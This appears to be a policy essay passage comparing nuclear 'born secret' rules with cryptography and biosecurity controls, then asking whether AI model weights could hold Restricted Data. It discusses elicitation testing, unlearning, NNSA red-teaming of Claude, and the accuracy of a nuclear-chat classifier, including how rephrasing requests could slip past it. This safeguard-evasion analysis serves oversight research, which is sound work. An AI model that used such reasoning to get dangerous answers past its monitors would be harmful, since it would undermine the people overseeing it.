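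Inman then required a board of senior staff to approve any new NSA request for an order. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. Inman also pointed out that Davida could have avoided an order by publishing his work instead of trying to patent it. This was a large gap in the law for an agency worried about the spread of ideas.

### What Inman wanted

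Academic cryptographers were by then making discoveries that government codebreakers had expected to keep to themselves. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes an early clash. (Mitchel Wallerstein was a consultant to the National Academy of Sciences, not the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein.) In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private member of an engineering society, warned the society that papers at its coming symposium might violate export law. The society held the symposium anyway, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support.

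In October 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. *Science* reported, in its own paraphrase, that the agency would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Commission had under the Atomic Energy Act. A 1980 summary of the NSA's position also mentioned a system "analogous" to the Act.

Inman had two main fears. Published research might show foreign governments that their codes were weak, leading them to replace codes the NSA could read. Private researchers might also rediscover the principles behind American equipment, which would help others attack it. The second danger could last for decades, since the government still used some encoding machines designed soon after the Second World War.

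In a speech in January 1979, Inman proposed a control that would apply to private authors, as the born-secret rule of 1946 did, but would be much narrower. It would cover only "a central core of critical cryptologic information", under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. The government would have to prove its case to a judge, perhaps in a special court, and compensate anyone who lost money.

His critics doubted that even a narrow rule would work. Davida told Congress in March 1980 that in computer science theory hardly differed from application, because a cheap microprocessor could quickly turn an abstract procedure into a cipher machine. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, argued that only poorer countries still lacked secure equipment, and that those countries were improving what they had. The United States, as the most computerised country, would lose the most if its banks and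 businesses used weak codes.

Inman conceded at the hearing that policing ideas would be "extraordinarily difficult". Hellman's argument about business is convincing, but he could not know which foreign messages the NSA was still reading, and Inman could not tell him. The public debate therefore lacked the evidence most important to the government's case.

### Review by invitation

The dispute also affected research funding. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research, told Leonard Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his cryptography proposal. The NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman, who had helped invent one of the best-known new ciphers, refused NSA money because he feared the agency might later classify his work. The Foundation approved his grant that December, but he had to let it review potentially classifiable results for up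 to 60 days before publishing them.

Meanwhile, the American Council on Education had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They had no access to secret evidence, so the lawyer asked them to accept provisionally that published cryptography could endanger national security. In May 1980 they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint.

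The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. An earlier draft had left open the possibility of the government going to court over a paper. Under the final plan, cryptographers could choose to send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would suggest changes or delays and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to accept the result.

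Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would prepare the way for a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. This is a good record for a voluntary scheme, but it covers only papers that authors chose to submit. The NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper might get published, especially as more people entered the field. A later law-review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called the voluntary system a failure and argued for legislation.

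The House committee had looked for an existing legal basis for controlling private cryptography and found none. It reported "no shred of evidence" that privately developed cryptographic ideas were born classified, but warned that they could become so through regulations or agreements while Congress did nothing. The committee criticised the NSA for telling authors it would prefer them not to publish but couldn't explain why, and urged the Foundation to resist NSA involvement in its cryptography grants on security grounds.

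### Export licences instead

Without a new law, the government relied on export control. The State Department put cipher equipment on the same list as weapons, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad or to send related unpublished technical data abroad. The list even covered the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government had adopted in 1977 for unclassified and commercial use.

Export rules do not make an idea secret, and Inman said in 1979 that he knew of no limits on publishing cryptography in the United States or sending the publications abroad. But the rules were vague enough to worry researchers. In May 1978 the Justice Department had privately advised the White House that the rules were unconstitutional where they restrained the publication of cryptographic ideas developed in the private sector. It thought a system of review before publication might be lawful if it had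 precise rules and proper safeguards. The opinion addressed a subject central to the Study Group's task, but the group did not receive it until well into its work, if at all.

In 1980 the Commerce Department examined the broader idea of monitoring all publicly available technical data that might help foreign rivals. It estimated that Americans had published 1.5 million scientific and technical reports in 1978 alone. It concluded that monitoring would be expensive and largely ineffective, partly because foreigners seldom learn to use a technology just by reading about it. The evidence from nuclear weapons is similar, but this reasoning applies less well to cryptography, where a published method can be enough for a programmer to write a working cipher.

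Export controls remained the government's main tool into the 1990s, when researchers such as Daniel Bernstein challenged them in court and companies complained of losing foreign sales. The National Research Council's *Policy Options for the Future* (1996) cautioned that lifting the controls would not by itself guarantee those sales. The government still relaxed them substantially by 2000, after strong encryption had become widely available in other countries.

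### Classified or unrestricted

The disputes over cryptography were part of a wider argument about university science. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken the country.

President Reagan responded by signing National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985. The White House directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from industrial development and production. The results are to remain unrestricted "to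 the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government is to use classification.

The directive lets officials either classify research or leave it alone, which discourages vague requests for researchers to be careful with unclassified results. Existing statutes, including export laws, still apply. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a contemporary article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

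The directive kept most biology research open, but it gave officials few options when a result was both dangerous and widely useful. Ordinary classification does not cover purely private research, and it shuts out most of the doctors and scientists who might need the results.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

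The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but omit methods and details that would help someone repeat the experiments. The editors were willing to wait, but they wanted a system for giving the omitted details to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them, and the government had none ready.

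At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, flu experts favoured eventually publishing both papers in full. The board then read revised versions and changed its advice on 30 March. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, and that knowing the mutations could help laboratories watch for them in wild viruses. Fouchier had also made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

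The board had defensible reasons for its reversal, but it had given nearly opposite advice within four months. Six members still thought Fouchier's paper was too dangerous to publish in full. If biology had a born-secret rule, both manuscripts would have been secret from the start, and the board would have been debating whether to declassify them. That would have given officials more time, but it would also have restricted the flu researchers who could explain the results. An American law would also have had limited force in Rotterdam.

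The Dutch government did have legal power over Fouchier's paper. It required him to get an export licence before sending the revised version to *Science*, and granted the licence in April. In biology, as in cryptography, an export law ended up covering research because no law dealt directly with secrecy.

### Rules that follow the money

After the dispute, American officials shifted their focus from finished papers to planned experiments. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a 2014 policy assigned some of that work to universities. In October 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for such experiments.

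A 2024 policy combined and widened these rules and was due to take effect in May 2025. But that month President Trump ordered a replacement and a halt to funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful in specified ways. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, bars federal support for such research and for certain research abroad. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies have 120 days to issue detailed guidance, and potentially dangerous projects remain paused in the meantime.

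The policy describes some research as too risky to undertake "in any circumstance", but its central prohibition concerns federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* had already noted that some American rules on such research apply only when it is federally funded. An entirely privately funded laboratory may therefore be exempt from them, though other laws govern possession of the most dangerous pathogens.

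The new policy is also not a secrecy rule. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal health-preparedness office, mentions safeguarding knowledge about high-risk experiments but says the policy is not meant to impede publication. A practical advantage of this approach is that there is no dangerous result to keep secret if the government refuses to fund a dangerous experiment and nobody else conducts it.

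### Five conditions for a nuclear-style rule

Nuclear weapon design had five features that made the born-secret rule easier to impose or less harmful to the public. Cryptography and biology had few of them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapon design, 1946 | Cryptography, around 1980 | Pathogen research, around 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government monopoly at the start | Yes | Partly | No |
| Definable subject | Mostly | No | No |
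| Few practitioners | Yes | Yes, outside government | No |
| Little civilian use | Yes | No | No |
| Scarce material needed to act on the knowledge | Yes | No | Partly |

The NSA had long dominated cryptography, but universities and companies were already catching up when Inman asked for new powers. Biologists had always worked in universities, hospitals and companies around the world. A born-secret rule would have taken existing freedoms from far more people than the Atomic Energy Act did in 1946.

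The boundaries of both subjects were also unclear. Ronald Rivest, Adleman's colleague, complained that the NSA's idea of cryptography was expanding into basic computer science. In biology, Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the July 2026 policy replaces rules built around a limited list of pathogens with a test of the research's possible consequences. The test can cover new threats that a list would miss, but it is harder to apply because scientists must predict what an experiment will produce.

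Cryptography resembled nuclear design mainly in having few practitioners. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers outside government, most of whom worked with one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. He added that the NSA was technically competent to judge the papers and that few caused problems. These conditions probably explain much of the voluntary scheme's success, but he warned that they did not hold in other sciences.

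Warhead designs had almost no civilian use, but in cryptography and biology civilian use was a strong argument against secrecy. Businesses needed good ciphers to protect their computers from fraud, and doctors needed research on pathogens to prepare vaccines and recognise outbreaks.

A scarce material differs from the other conditions because it reduces the harm when secrecy fails, as it did with nuclear weapons. Someone with a published cipher needs only a computer to use it. Biology falls between the two. Recreating a virus takes skill and equipment, but companies sell synthetic DNA to order. In June 2026 technology executives and scientists urged Congress to require screening and records of these orders, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Such a law would control a material without restricting knowledge.

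The case for secrecy is stronger in biology than it was in nuclear design, because a leak could do harm sooner when no scarce material is needed. But judging by the other four conditions, secrecy would probably be harder to maintain in biology and would obstruct more useful work.

### What openness gained and risked

Opponents of broad secrecy rules can point to cryptography, where researchers published new ciphers, attacked one another's designs and gradually learned which ones were secure. People now rely on those ciphers whenever they pay online or send a private message. If every new cipher had been born secret, only people with clearances could have tested it, and foreign researchers would probably have developed the civilian field instead. The NSA may have lost valuable intelligence, but it has never published enough evidence for outsiders to weigh that loss against the benefits.

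The opposite reading is that the country was lucky, because voluntary systems work only if authors cooperate and recognise the danger in time. The NSA could not require anyone to hand over the blockbuster paper it feared. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the biosecurity board gave its advice. Nobody has publicly traced an attack or outbreak to the two flu papers, but that is weak evidence of safety when the danger is a rare disaster that a single misuse could cause.

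On balance, restraint seems to have been the better choice in cryptography. The evidence from biology is less reassuring, and it favours reviewing dangerous experiments before they begin over trying to suppress the papers afterwards. Such reviews can still miss work that involves no experiment. The July 2026 policy covers plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. But it exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the research involves what the policy calls an "entity of concern". For now, an interagency group will monitor work that combines biology and AI.

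## Testing whether a model's weights hold restricted knowledge

A company that trains a language model could create Restricted Data without intending to or noticing. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that some models may already have been born secret. To check a particular model, someone would have to test what its weights hold, and people who know the secrets would have to judge the answers.

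### Could a model already be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, treat a model's answers as the simpler case. A chatbot's explanation of how to build a nuclear weapon may communicate Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. The government made the same claim about Howard Morland's magazine article in 1979. For the weights, Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models. If the public could retrieve nuclear information from an open-weight model, the model might be secret from the moment training encoded that information. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only a closed model's outputs would be secret.

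The Energy Department's regulation, Part 1045, supports their claims about open models better than their claims about closed ones. The eCFR text defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", apart from the medium that carries it, and classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. If someone can get a secret out of a weights file by asking the model questions, the file at least reveals it. But the definition doesn't depend on who has access. A weapons report is classified whether it is on a park bench or in a safe, and a filter, like a safe, only restricts access. If an open weights file contains Restricted Data, so does an identical file on a company's server.

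The distinction fits the criminal offences better. Communicating Restricted Data can be a crime, but merely possessing it is not, as Energy Department witnesses told Congress in 1980. A company with a perfect filter would possess the information without communicating it, while a company that posts the weights communicates whatever they contain. So Zhang and Henderson's result is sensible, but it depends more on what the company does with the file than on the file's legal status.

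They also suggest that perhaps only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be secret. Officials do something similar with paper documents when they mark individual paragraphs, provided the sections are "reasonably segregable". A weights file is much harder to divide because training spreads what a model learns over many numbers, which also contribute to unrelated answers.

The government could also invoke the compilation doctrine, under which open facts can become secret when combined. A model's answer that joins two public facts into a secret statement would be an association under Part 1045. Classifying the entire weights file on the ground that it draws on so much of the open literature is harder to justify, since university libraries also draw on that literature and are not classified. For a private company's model, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy would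 also have to sign the decision.

Read literally, Part 1045 already requires developers to get a review before publication. Until the review, an author must protect the material at the highest classification level it might need and mark it as a working paper. A physicist with a manuscript can manage this, but a company that trains models would have to guess which of its files might contain secrets, then protect the unfinished versions as well as the final one.

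### What the developer must expect

Prosecutors would have to prove both that the weights contain a secret and that the developer had the required state of mind. For the ten-year offence, that means at least reason to expect harm or a foreign advantage. Zhang and Henderson think that developers' own warnings could supply the proof. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it was "substantially closer" to risks it had warned of a year earlier, including nuclear ones. Zhang and Henderson also think that Judge Warren, in his *Progressive* ruling, inferred the publisher's state of mind from the danger of the article. On that reading, a company that warned about its models and then released the weights would have a weak defence.

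A general warning about future models is still much less specific than the warning the magazine received about the article itself. Warren's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The argument would also favor companies that never test their models, because those that test and publish their worries create evidence against themselves.

Zhang and Henderson write that there is a high chance a model itself "will be held liable" for communicating Restricted Data. This wording is loose because Part 1045's definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies and governments, but not software. The defendant would have to be the developer or perhaps a user. Zhang and Henderson also repeat the doubtful claim that the government classified the Princeton student John Phillips's paper on bomb design. Neither point affects their main argument about weights.

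### State laws on the same danger

If the Atomic Energy Act covers AI models, it may also override state laws about them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill, which never became law, would have made developers of some large models liable for critical harms, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Critics said national security was a federal matter.

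Zhang and Henderson think the critics may have been right about the law, at least for nuclear information. Under field pre-emption, states cannot regulate a subject that Congress has reserved for the federal government. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may have that effect because it has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state powers. But the Act's section on cooperation with the states does preserve their authority to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. That clause refers only to its own section, so it may not settle the question.

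Even if they are right, the Act would displace only part of such a bill, since Restricted Data does not include chemical or biological knowledge. California could also argue that SB 1047 regulated something different, because it imposed liability for a disaster, whereas the federal offence is disclosing a secret, whether or not anyone is hurt. A state law that required developers to test for nuclear secrets before release would be more vulnerable, because it would regulate almost exactly the same thing as the Act.

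### Recall, recombination and derivation

Training adjusts a language model's weights until the model predicts text well. The trained model can then produce a correct answer about nuclear weapons in several ways, and the differences matter legally.

The simplest case is recall. If a passage appeared often enough in the training text, the model may be able to repeat it nearly word for word. The weight file then resembles a document with errors mixed in. If someone had trained a model on a leaked weapons report and the model could recite it, an official could compare the recitation with the original and would have fairly good grounds for classifying the file.

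A model can also combine facts from several pages of its training text into an answer that no single page contains, when a user asks the right question. Morland did much the same with encyclopaedia articles and conversations. The weights hold the parts of the answer, but it is debatable whether they hold the whole answer before anyone asks for it. The same question arises for a library, although there the reader has to combine the facts.

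Finally, a model may derive the answer during use. Developers can connect it to tools that search the internet, run calculations and execute programs, and let it work for a long time. Like a physicist, it can propose an idea, calculate the consequences, find a mistake and try again. The result may be in neither the weights nor the training text.

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed clearances because of what they might deduce, but the government did not classify their education. By analogy, what a model derives about weapons could be secret as soon as the model produces it, while the weights would hold only the skill used to derive it. A rule that classified this skill would soon cover any model good enough at physics, even though Part 1045 presumes that basic science is unclassified.

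Testers can partly separate these cases. They can remove the model's tools and check whether it still gives the same answer, or search the training text for a matching passage. Usually only the developer can do that search, because people who download a model's weights seldom get its training data. A model may also recall one fact, recombine two others and derive a fourth in a single answer.

### How hard to look

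Whether a model "contains" a secret also depends on how hard someone tries to get it out. This process, called elicitation, can involve better prompts, repeated attempts, tools or further training. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time.

Suppose a model has probability *p* of giving the secret on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that the secret appears at least once in *n* attempts is

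1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000, the results are as follows.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A tester who asks 100 times will therefore probably see nothing and may report that the model doesn't have the information, while someone who asks the same model 3,000 times will probably get it. A rule that classified weights by what they contain would have to specify how much effort a test requires, or the result would depend on the tester's patience and budget.

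The assumption that attempts are independent also matters. Suppose the question can be phrased in two ways, one that never works and one that works 1 time in 500. A tester who picks one at random and sticks to it still has an average success rate of 1 in 1,000 per attempt. But the chance of success in 1,000 attempts falls from 63 to 43 percent, because half the time the tester has chosen the useless phrasing. Trying several phrasings would be better than repeating one.

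A good test should measure whether a user with a given level of skill could both find the restricted information and recognise it. A user who gets the right answer once in 1,000 attempts hasn't necessarily learned it, because the other 999 answers are wrong. A weapons designer might spot the right one, but a beginner wouldn't know which to believe, and checking them all could take longer than doing the research. In the extreme case, a program that printed random letters would eventually print any secret without containing it.

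The 1945 rules for the Smyth Report are a precedent for specifying the effort, because their test of rediscovery set a number of scientists and a time limit. A modern version could specify the number of attempts, the tools, the amount of computing, the user's training and how much the tester may reveal in the question. It should also compare the user with someone who has the same time and a good library but no model. Otherwise, a model might fail the test for giving information that anyone could look up.

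### Taking the knowledge out

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model through data filtering, which means deleting dangerous documents from the training text before training starts. They can also try to remove the knowledge later through unlearning, which means training the finished model further so that it can no longer produce certain information.

Filtering training data works most directly against recall, since a model cannot reproduce a document it was not trained on. It is less certain to prevent recombination, because the parts may be in ordinary textbooks. Removing all of those textbooks would also make the model useless to reactor engineers. A narrower filter requires someone to know where reactor physics ends and weapon design begins, and the Energy Department's detailed guides to that boundary are classified.

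After unlearning, the developer has to check whether the information is gone or the model has merely stopped giving it. For example, a model might state ten related facts before unlearning and none afterwards. A tester retrains it on five of them and asks about the other five. If it answers four correctly, the information may still have been in the weights, because the retraining didn't include those facts. The tester then has to repeat the exercise with a model that never learned any of the ten. If that model also gets four right, it probably inferred them from the five it was trained on, and the test has measured reasoning ability instead of retained knowledge.

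This difference could matter legally as well as technically. A file that reveals a secret after a little unrelated training arguably still contains it, just as an encrypted report would. But if the tester has to teach the model the secret, the secret came from the tester. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so even a thorough test of its ordinary answers would miss what users could recover by retraining it.

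Neither method stops a model from using information that it gets from a prompt or finds online. If a user pastes a weapons report into the prompt, a capable model may be able to explain it, even if its training text contained nothing on the subject. That wouldn't show that the weights held the secret, because the secret was in the report. A filtered model connected to the internet might also find the pages that the developer left out of its training, so developers have to consider the model's tools as well as its weights.

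### The nuclear agency's tests of Claude

Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, have red-teamed AI models, which means trying to make them misbehave in order to find their weaknesses. They began with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed these tests were the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment.

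Neither side disclosed what the tests found. Outsiders don't know whether Claude produced anything the agency considered secret, how many attempts the experts made, or whether they compared its answers with public sources.

President Biden wanted the agency to be able to do this routinely. The *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in October 2024, gave the Department 120 days to seek to develop rapid, systematic tests of nuclear and radiological risks. These were to include automated tests, red teaming by people and classified tests "using restricted data". The memorandum also called for ways to transfer government, open-weight and privately owned models securely to the testing facilities. A tester who can compare a model's answers with real secrets has a large advantage over a company that has to guess. But the questions and answers may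 then be secret, so few of the developer's staff could see them.

After a year of red teaming, the agency and Anthropic started building a classifier for everyday use, which they announced on 21 August 2025. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that a conversation is about weapons development, written so that the company's staff could lawfully see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts, some dangerous and some innocent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The agency checked the results, and Anthropic revised the classifier and tested it again.

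Anthropic reports that in preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that the classifier wrongly passed the other 5.2 percent of dangerous prompts as harmless.

The figures also imply that the test was very unlike ordinary use. If the classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2 percent of dangerous prompts that it missed, and these made up 3.8 percent of all prompts, then about 73 percent of the prompts were dangerous. A test of 300 prompts would then include only about 81 innocent ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 percent of innocent conversations would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them, so the test cannot rule out a false-positive rate nearly that high.

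Even a low rate of false alarms would matter because dangerous conversations are rare in practice. Suppose there are 100 of them among a million conversations on nuclear subjects. At the measured detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95. If it also flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, it would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, or more than 100 for every dangerous conversation it caught.

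In ordinary use, the classifier raised some false alarms. During news coverage of events in the Middle East, it flagged conversations about nuclear weapons that were only about the news. Anthropic then correctly identified these as harmless using a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from the company's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is useful evidence that it works outside the laboratory, though red teamers writing deliberately alarming prompts may be easier to catch than someone hiding their purpose.

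Someone could also rephrase a request until the classifier missed it. If each version had an independent 5.2 percent chance of passing, matching the classifier's miss rate, at least one of 20 would pass about 66 percent of the time. In practice, the classifier would probably catch or miss similar requests together, and the earlier requests might alert the company. When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was an experimental addition that monitored only part of Claude traffic.

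Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a strong objection if the worry is that Claude could repeat secrets, but a weaker one if the worry is that it could piece together a weapon design from public information, as the Nth Country physicists did. Their success doesn't prove that Claude could do the same, and the unpublished tests would be the most helpful evidence on whether it can.

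Because the classifier examines conversations, it also cannot show what the weights contain. It would flag a clear request for help with a weapon even if the model could not give useful help. Screening conversations may be enough for a company that sells access through its own servers, but it gives no protection once people can download the weights, because they can run the model without the classifier.

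### Grading answers without giving them away

Anthropic found that the hardest part of the project was the limits on what each side could share. The agency had to keep its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Artificial prompts solved much of this problem. The agency's experts only had to judge whether a prompt was about something dangerous, without telling Anthropic whether an answer was correct.

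Testing the weights is harder because it matters whether the model's answers are correct. Suppose a developer without clearances asks its model the same weapon design question repeatedly, gets eight different answers and sends them to the government. If officials say that one is a problem, they reveal which is closest to the truth. The government confirmed Morland's article in much the same way when it sued to block it in 1979. The no-comment rule forbids such confirmation, even by a developer's employees who have access to the secrets.

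Officials could say only whether the model had passed, without discussing individual answers. That reveals less, but the developer can't tell what to fix. It might filter out far too much, or make a change that stops the model from answering the exact test questions but leaves the knowledge intact. If the developer keeps submitting slightly different versions, the pattern of passes and failures may gradually reveal what officials withheld.

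Giving some people clearances helps, because they could see a secret test result and adjust a model accordingly, though they could not explain the reason to most of their colleagues. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to supply its models to the national laboratories, it said that researchers with clearances would review some uses and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. A large company can employ such people much more easily than a university group or a small firm can. Zhang and Henderson similarly argue that informal conversations with the government may work for a handful of big AI laboratories but not for smaller developers. They want a clear process open to all developers, and official thresholds for when a model raises the question of nuclear secrets.

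The government has expanded its opportunities to test models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the tests. Developers often give the center models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026). This is closer to testing the weights than testing the finished product would be, because safeguards may make a model refuse to give information that its weights hold. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. An interagency task force gives feedback on the evaluations, and its subjects include radiological and nuclear security, according to the Department of Energy.

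### The rules as they stood in 2026

Official guidance in 2026 mostly concerned what government employees may type into AI systems. On 30 March, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO 2026) told agencies that their staff must not enter classified information into systems connected to the internet or to other unapproved networks. Its notice mentions that some systems may change their "internal parameters" in response to new information, but does not address whether those parameters become classified if the information was. The notice is based on the executive order for ordinary classification and does not mention Restricted Data.

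The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy approved that December and amended the next month, comes a little closer. Staff who are unsure whether information is classified must ask an expert before putting it into a model. If a model unexpectedly produces controlled information, they must treat this as spillage (sensitive data turning up where it shouldn't be). The Department therefore recognises that a model may reveal something the user did not put in.

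The policy also requires staff to follow the security markings on any data they use to train a model, and to control access to models according to the sensitivity of that data. This is workable for a model trained on marked documents, because it treats the model much like a copy of them. It doesn't settle how to handle a model trained only on public text, which has no markings. The policy doesn't govern outside developers, and it exempts basic and applied research as well as national security systems.

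The weapons laboratories have faced this problem in their own work. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built a prototype model by federated learning, in which each laboratory trains on its own data and shares only the weights. The software averages the weights and sends them back for another round of training. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* reports that the laboratories first agreed on rules for transferring weights. The original documents stay where they are, but the weights carry what the model learned from them, so they cannot be assumed harmless.

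The project's leader at Sandia, Siva Rajamanickam, said that commercial language models often answer questions relevant to the NNSA's work poorly because they lack the laboratories' specialised data. This gives Khlaaf's objection some support, but a model that is a poor assistant to professional weapons designers can still tell a beginner something new. In June 2026, the NNSA announced the first cloud computing system approved across its sites for Secret Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). The system, built with Amazon, will also host AI work. It could hold models trained on real secrets, whose classification would be easier to decide.

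The White House set up a more formal process in June 2026, but for the risk of cyberattacks. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, directs officials to develop classified tests of models' ability to attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass a secret threshold. Developers may ask whether their model does, and may voluntarily give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials are to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order does not mention nuclear knowledge, and it states that nothing in the section on this process authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

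The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same director sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already work for the agencies and have secure facilities, assess the standards independently. This might also suit nuclear tests, because the assessors could see the secrets without being part of either the developer or the agency that guards those secrets, though they still could not tell the public why a model had failed.

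## Choosing what to control: research, weights, access or outputs

A rule modelled on born secrecy could restrict research into more capable AI models, the release of a model's weights, the use of a model that a company runs on its own servers, or the answers a model generates. The Atomic Energy Act makes no such distinction for nuclear weapons, because a theory, a report and a spoken explanation can all be Restricted Data.

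| Point of control | Trigger | Who decides | Enforcement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Work that would make general-purpose AI more capable | An international body | Inspections, penalties, monitoring of chips and staff | Small experiments are hard to detect |
| Weights | A model's ability to help make weapons | The developer, or an agency with new powers | Security against theft, a ban or licence for release | Nobody can recall a released copy |
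| Outputs | Controlled technical data in an answer to a foreign user | The Commerce and State departments | Filters, penalties for the developer | There are too many answers to classify |
| Access | A government letter naming a model | The Commerce Department | The company screens its users or switches the model off | It fails once others hold the weights |

### Research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored training above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100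 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

A limit on computing would become less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²², the threshold for monitoring, in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research as well.

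The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training it outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. An international Research Controls division would classify restricted research as either "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

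Scher and colleagues cite the 1946 Act as a precedent for restricting dangerous information in advance. They acknowledge that the question of whether the Act can constitutionally be applied to private people has never been settled, and conclude that such a rule needs an agency to decide day to day what information it covers. They say that the NNSA does this for nuclear secrets, although Part 1045 gives the main decisions to the Energy Department's Office of Classification.

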